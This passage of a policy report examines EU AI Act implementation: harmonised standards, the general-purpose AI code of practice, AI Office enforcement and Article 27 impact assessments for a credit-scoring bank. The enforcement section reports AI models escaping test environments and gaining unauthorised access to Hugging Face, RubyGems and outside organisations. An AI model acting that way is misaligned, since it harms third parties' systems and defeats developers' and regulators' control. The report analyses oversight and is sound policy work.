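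The Commission refused to copy the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good reason not to ban people with commercial interests, but it does little to justify keeping those interests secret, since experts can name their employers and still take part.

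The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, which the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it subjects standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced.

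In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes, agendas and lists of participants. The legal basis for AI standards looks firmer than the 2021 paper suggested, but the leading cases were about crushed stone and toys and required no judgement about how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

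### The case for using standards

An article in The European Files, written from the standards bodies' side, argues that standards turn abstract legislation into measurable criteria. This is useful because a bank or an authority can compare wrongful refusals at two credit-scoring firms only if both firms measure them in the same way. The Commission adds that industry has the technical knowledge needed to write such methods, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. The argument is stronger for measurement than for deciding which results are good enough, because that decision is not purely technical.

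The Commission also seems to review the substance of draft standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, as a way to meet Article 17, partly because the standard's concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's.

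But the checklist for these reviews shows how poorly the product-safety model suits some of the Act's requirements. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, yet it should not interpret the law. A risk management standard would have to interpret "acceptable" to set a maximum gap between groups, and without a maximum the provider chooses. The checklist also says that requirements should apply to the product, not to the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly avoid dealing with the company, but the Commission has still cited one.

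Fundamental rights are the hardest subject for standards to cover. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret these rights. The objection is persuasive, but leaving rights out of the standards could be worse, because each provider would then interpret them alone, without a public enquiry or a review by the Commission. Civil society makes up only 9% of JTC 21, but a company need not involve it at all in its own decisions. A standard can also make engineers consider harms they might otherwise overlook, as the draft on risk management does by defining harm broadly.

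Standards are therefore a reasonable place to specify which rights a provider must consider and how it must test for problems, but a poor place to decide how much unequal treatment people must tolerate. Common specifications would suit that decision better, because the Commission would have to answer for them publicly and representatives of the member states would vote on them.

The Commission seems to prefer improving the existing system. In October 2026 it proposed a reform of EU standardisation law that, EUbusiness reports, would keep common specifications as a "targeted fallback", require standards bodies to ensure effective participation by civil society, and make standards developed under EU law free to read in dedicated repositories. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and JTC 21 may well finish its first set of AI standards before they agree.

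## The code of practice for general-purpose AI and the fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act's code of practice and fundamental rights impact assessment do not come from product-safety law, and neither was in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The code is for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which have no single purpose for a product standard to address. The assessment is for certain deployers of high-risk systems, including a bank that buys the credit-scoring system described earlier.

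### Who wrote the code and who signed it

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

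Article 55 covers all this in a few lines, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply the detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting. In a statement reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the chairs of the safety chapter say the Commission appointed them as independent experts nine months before they finished. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants took part.

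The chairs wrote the code of practice, and the participants commented on successive drafts but had no vote. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Critics of JTC 21 could therefore make some of the same complaints about the code. But the code took nine months to draft, while the first harmonised standard took three years. The code is also free for anyone to read.

The code came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate for demonstrating compliance. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55.

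By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not signatories either. There is no deadline for signing, but a provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. xAI must do so for the transparency and copyright duties.

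### From the company's framework to incident reports

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a company first writes a framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, who is responsible, and which risks it will accept. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework and reviews the framework at least once a year.

The company then identifies the risks of each model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, it gathers information, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its likelihood and severity. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar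 to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Next, the company compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. These are usually "tiers" based on what the model can do. The company has to justify its tiers and leave a safety margin, and it may go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Suppose two companies each have a model that can break into a poorly defended network without help, but not a well-defended one. The first company has set its critical tier at any unaided break-in, so it must add safeguards or hold the model back. The second has set the tier at unaided break-ins to well-defended networks, so it may release its model with fewer safeguards. Both have followed the code, much as a credit-scoring firm can follow Article 9 with either a 2-point or a 4-point limit.

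By the time it releases the model, the company must normally send the AI Office a model report. In it, the company describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and states what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The public gets only summaries of the framework and the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

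When a company's model is involved in a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm. The company has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company therefore sets the acceptable level of risk here too, but the code constrains it more than Article 9 constrains the credit-scoring firm. The company cannot leave out the most awkward subjects, because the code makes four risks compulsory. The AI Office also receives the company's reasoning without asking for it, whereas a market surveillance authority sees a high-risk provider's risk file only on request.

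### Why the code is weaker than a harmonised standard

Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available (Articles 53 and 55), but only the standard would give them a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so their providers cannot yet obtain it.

Companies still have reasons to sign the code. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and it must take their commitments under it into account when it sets a fine (Article 101). A company that uses its own method has to persuade the AI Office that the method is adequate, without an agreed text to cite.

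In 2026 the European Union also rewrote Article 56(6), the paragraph on assessing codes. The original allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but the new version omits that power. The AI Office and the AI Board previously assessed a code's adequacy together. The Commission now does this itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

The Commission chose the people who drafted the code, judges whether the code is good enough, and enforces the Act against the companies that signed it. This puts a lot of power in one institution. But it also makes clear who is answerable for the code, whereas the Commission has disputed who is answerable for harmonised standards.

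### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 already applied when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days before the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

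The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Until then, Mätzler had found supervision "very cooperative". The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

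Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the requests concerned security, independent external testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission separately pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

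In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models got out of the test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the public and to the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI was obliged to report it, but that the duty might not extend to future incidents.

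In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the break-in, and Anthropic over a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeats this account without verifying it. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has confirmed that the AI Office sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but did not name the companies.

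The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies to models still in testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market, and that there is no consensus on unreleased models. Where a company never releases a model, the wording of Article 2(8) favours the view that the Act does not apply. The code cannot settle the dispute, because a voluntary promise does not widen the Act's scope.

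A second incident exposed a weakness in reporting. In May 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report. It adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Unlike the Act's definition of a serious incident, the code mentions computer break-ins. OpenAI has signed the code, but the company itself makes the first judgement about whether a breach is serious. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (30 November 2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

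*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that in September a Commission spokesperson said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned recalls as a last resort. By early December there was no public record of a fine, restriction or recall under these powers, and no published finding on the Hugging Face break-in. Four months is a short time for such an investigation. The AI Office has so far questioned a company's account of its own safety but has not publicly overruled one.

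### Which deployers must assess fundamental rights

Article 27 will apply to deployers from December 2027. It covers public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, when they use any system listed in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, even though the software they use to rank job applicants is high-risk.

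Article 27 applies to the bank because its AI system scores people for credit. The bank must address six points in writing before it first uses the system. The table gives two invented sets of answers, and nothing in the article clearly rules out the shorter set.

| Required item | Short answer | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|
| How the bank will use the system | To support decisions on personal loans | The system refuses low scores outright, and a loan officer decides cases near the cut-off |
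| Period and frequency of use | Daily, with no end date | About 12,000 applications a year, with a review after one year |
| People and groups affected | Loan applicants | Applicants, with an estimate of how many belong to group B |
| Specific risks of harm | Wrongful refusals | Estimated wrongful refusals in each group of the bank's own applicants |
| Human oversight | Staff can override the score | Which refusals staff review, how long they have, and how often they disagree with the score |
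| Response if harm occurs | Customers can complain | Who reconsiders a refusal, by when, and what size of gap makes the bank stop using the system |

The entry on risks shows why the deployer's view matters. In the test, the rate of wrongful refusals was 4% in group A and 7% in group B. The overall rate still met the software firm's 5% limit because only a fifth of the people tested were from group B.

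Suppose the bank has 10,000 creditworthy applicants a year, half of them from group B. At the same error rates, it would wrongly refuse 200 people in group A and 350 in group B, or 5.5% overall. The system passed the firm's test, but its error rate at this bank would exceed the firm's own limit. The firm may not know who the bank's customers are, and the bank can easily calculate the overall rate if it has the error rate for each group. But the firm must supply performance figures for specific groups only "when appropriate" (Article 13), and Article 27 does not oblige the bank to do the calculation.

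The bank must update the assessment if any of the six items changes. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has made. That saves work, but a bank that simply adopts the provider's assessment would miss the difference between the provider's test population and its own customers.

### What Article 27 leaves out

The bank does not have to consult loan applicants. A recital suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society, but recitals create no duties. The bank also does not have to publish its assessment. It reports the results to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank will usually be the national financial supervisor. Public authorities must also put a summary of their findings in the EU database, although the entries for policing and migration are not public.

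Article 27 also sets no threshold above which the bank must refuse to use the system. The bank could record the 5.5% figure, describe its complaints procedure, notify the supervisor and start scoring applicants. Under Article 26, however, a deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights within the meaning of Article 79. A frank impact assessment could provide that reason, which gives a cautious legal department an incentive to keep the assessment vague.

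Data protection law goes further on some of these points. The bank will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, because it evaluates people automatically and bases important decisions on the results. For that assessment, it must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". If a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before it begins processing the data.

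Under the 2026 amendment, the bank may refer to this assessment, or copy relevant parts of it, where the assessment already meets a requirement of Article 27. This avoids duplicate work, and the copied parts may be better than what the bank would have written for Article 27 alone. But the bank could also assume that its work on personal data covers fundamental rights as a whole.

### A method or a form

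The bank will notify the supervisor by submitting a completed template, which the AI Office was still drafting in December 2025 with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Under the 2026 amendment, the template must now support a questionnaire that helps deployers comply "in a simplified manner", including through an automated tool, and must include space for references to the data protection assessment.

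Mantelero has argued for a more demanding method. The deployer would first describe the system and its setting, then assess each affected right separately, rating the likelihood of harm (how probable it is and how many people are exposed) and its severity (how grave it is and how hard to reverse). It would then choose safeguards and repeat the rating. Keeping the rights separate matters because, with a single overall score, the bank could offset discrimination against group B with, say, excellent data security.

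The objection is that an organisation can fill in a questionnaire without changing anything. The short answers in the table would take an afternoon to write, and an automated tool could produce them faster. Mantelero's method makes empty answers harder to write because it requires reasons for each rating, but the bank would still choose the ratings and could rate the gap between the groups as "low".

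FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the best evidence on how organisations might handle the duty. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers carried out 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviews covered AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Eighteen members of the public also took part in focus groups and interviews.

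None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. They rarely considered other rights. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. People discussing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. Providers and deployers relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, but FRA considers it insufficient on its own, partly because people tend to trust a system's output too much.

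The study is small, did not cover banks or insurers, and took place before anyone had to comply with Article 27, so it cannot show how deployers will behave once they have a template and a supervisor. But it does show that many deployers start from very little, which weakens the objection to forms. Some interviewees asked for templates because they did not know which questions to ask, and even a plain list of rights would be an improvement for them. Several also expected the Act to help providers build better systems.

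The findings are less encouraging about the option to reuse data protection assessments, because deployers already concentrate on data protection and the amendment makes it easier for them to assess nothing else. A good template could counter this by requiring deployers to address each relevant right separately and to estimate the harm for their own population. The bank, for example, would have to record the figure of 350 people.

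FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise. Article 27 provides little such oversight. It does not require the supervisor to approve the bank's assessment, reply to it or read it. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of Article 26 but not of Article 27, so the penalty for a missing or worthless assessment depends on national law. Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can request the documents when they need them for their work, and can in some cases ask the market surveillance authority to arrange technical tests of the system (Article 77). FRA warns that such bodies may lack the resources for these tasks.
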